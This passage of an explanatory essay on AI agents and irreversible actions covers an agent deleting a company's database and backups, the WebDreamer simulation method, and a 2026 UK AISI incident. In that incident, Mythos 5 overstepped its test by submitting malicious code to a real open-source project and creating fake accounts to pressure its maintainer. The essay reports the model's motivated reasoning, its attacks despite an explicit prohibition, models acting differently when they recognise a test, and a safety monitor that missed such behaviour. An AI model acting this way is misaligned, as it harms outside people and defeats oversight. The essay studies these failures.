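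PocketOS had a test copy and backups, but the agent's access extended beyond the test copy, and one command could destroy both the data and the backups. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its database and a 1% chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of losing both in the same year. If the two are always lost together, because one command deletes both, the chance is 1%.

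Botcrawl reports that after more than 30 hours, Crane still had no clear answer from Railway, and his company was running on an old backup with large gaps. He later announced that Railway had restored the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote that Railway would now delay deletions requested in this way.

The same command from the same agent would therefore have done far less harm after the change. Whether a command can be undone depends on where the backups are, how long the system waits, and who can cancel, rather than on the command itself. It also depends on what people know. A way to recover the data existed all along, but for more than a day Crane couldn't use it, like a walker in fog who doesn't know which route back across the lake will hold.

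Undoing an error takes less prediction than avoiding it. At PocketOS, it would have been enough to foresee that something might delete the data someday, and to keep a copy where the same command couldn't reach it. Nobody had to foresee that an agent would find a token in an unrelated file. The designer makes this forecast so that the agent doesn't have to. Once errors are recoverable, the agent can also learn by trial and error again.

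But some actions can't be undone. A backup can restore a deleted file, but nothing can make people forget a secret an agent has published or bring back a patient after a fatal dose. For such actions, the learner has to abstain, ask, or predict.

### Predicting what a click will do

An agent can also try an action in a model before taking it. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this on websites, using a language model as its predictive model:

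1. The agent lists several things it could do next, such as clicking a particular button.
2. The language model describes in words what would probably happen after each.
3. It scores how much each imagined result would help with the task.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, observes the real page, and starts again.

In tests on copies of real websites, WebDreamer, which simulates actions before taking them, completed about 24% of tasks, compared with about 18% for an agent that didn't simulate its actions. An agent that tried different actions and went back when they failed completed about 26%, but it needed many more interactions with the sites. So undoing worked slightly better than predicting when the agent could undo its actions, but on a live shopping site it may not be able to undo an order.

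All three agents failed at most of the tasks, though they used language models from 2024. Safety also depends on how an agent scores the outcomes it predicts. An agent that scores only progress towards its task may correctly predict that deleting a storage volume will remove an error message, and never consider what else the volume contains. To avoid a harmful action, the agent has to predict the harm and count it against the action.

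### When the agent knows better

A test in July 2026 shows that even a correct prediction of harm may not be enough to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One model, Claude Mythos 5 from the AI company Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do.

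According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

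During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. If it had attacked only because of this false belief, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. They took the summary the model would have received after a context compaction just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version, they let the model continue its task in some runs, while another AI system simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

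With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction worked far better than the facts had, but 12% is a high failure rate for an explicit prohibition. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such a rule in the model's main instructions, where it might have had more effect.

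The model's reasoning before an attack often gave little weight to the danger. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models sometimes gave bad reasons for answering that he or she was simulated, and Mythos 5 did so most often. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers use such assistants too. We can write the proper effect of this evidence as

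new odds that the maintainer is simulated = old odds × (chance of such a file if simulated ÷ chance of such a file if real)

If the file is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". A general lack of ability probably doesn't explain it, since less capable models from the same company gave fewer invalid reasons.

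The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios where an attack on an outsider might help with the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it didn't attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
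| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's perfect record less reassuring, since a model that holds back mainly because an attack looks difficult may attack when one looks easy.

The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models were much more likely to recognize that their behaviour was being tested and might act differently elsewhere. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were made up, so it might have attacked less if it had believed that real people were involved.

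This objection also applies to the replays of the original incident, since the maintainer in them really was simulated. But Mythos 5 rarely reasoned that the results were made up, and the attack in July had a real target. Its reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because the researchers can't verify whether a model's written reasoning reflects what caused its behaviour.

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions has two possible explanations. The model may have had the right information during the task and acted against it. Or it may have arrived at the right prediction only when somebody asked, because its training to avoid harm carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the second explanation possible but lacked the details of the model's training needed to test it. In either case, the model's ability to predict the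 harm didn't protect anyone, because a prediction prevents harm only if the learner acts on it.

Engineers could try to connect the two from outside with a safety filter. Before an agent does anything that affects the internet, a separate program could ask the model whether the action would harm a real person, and block it if the answer was yes. With four or more of the added facts, the filter would probably have stopped Mythos 5 more often than not. With the original summary, it might well have let the attack through, because the model often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report a similar weakness in a monitor at Anthropic, which would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

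AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders even if a model wrongly classifies them as simulated.
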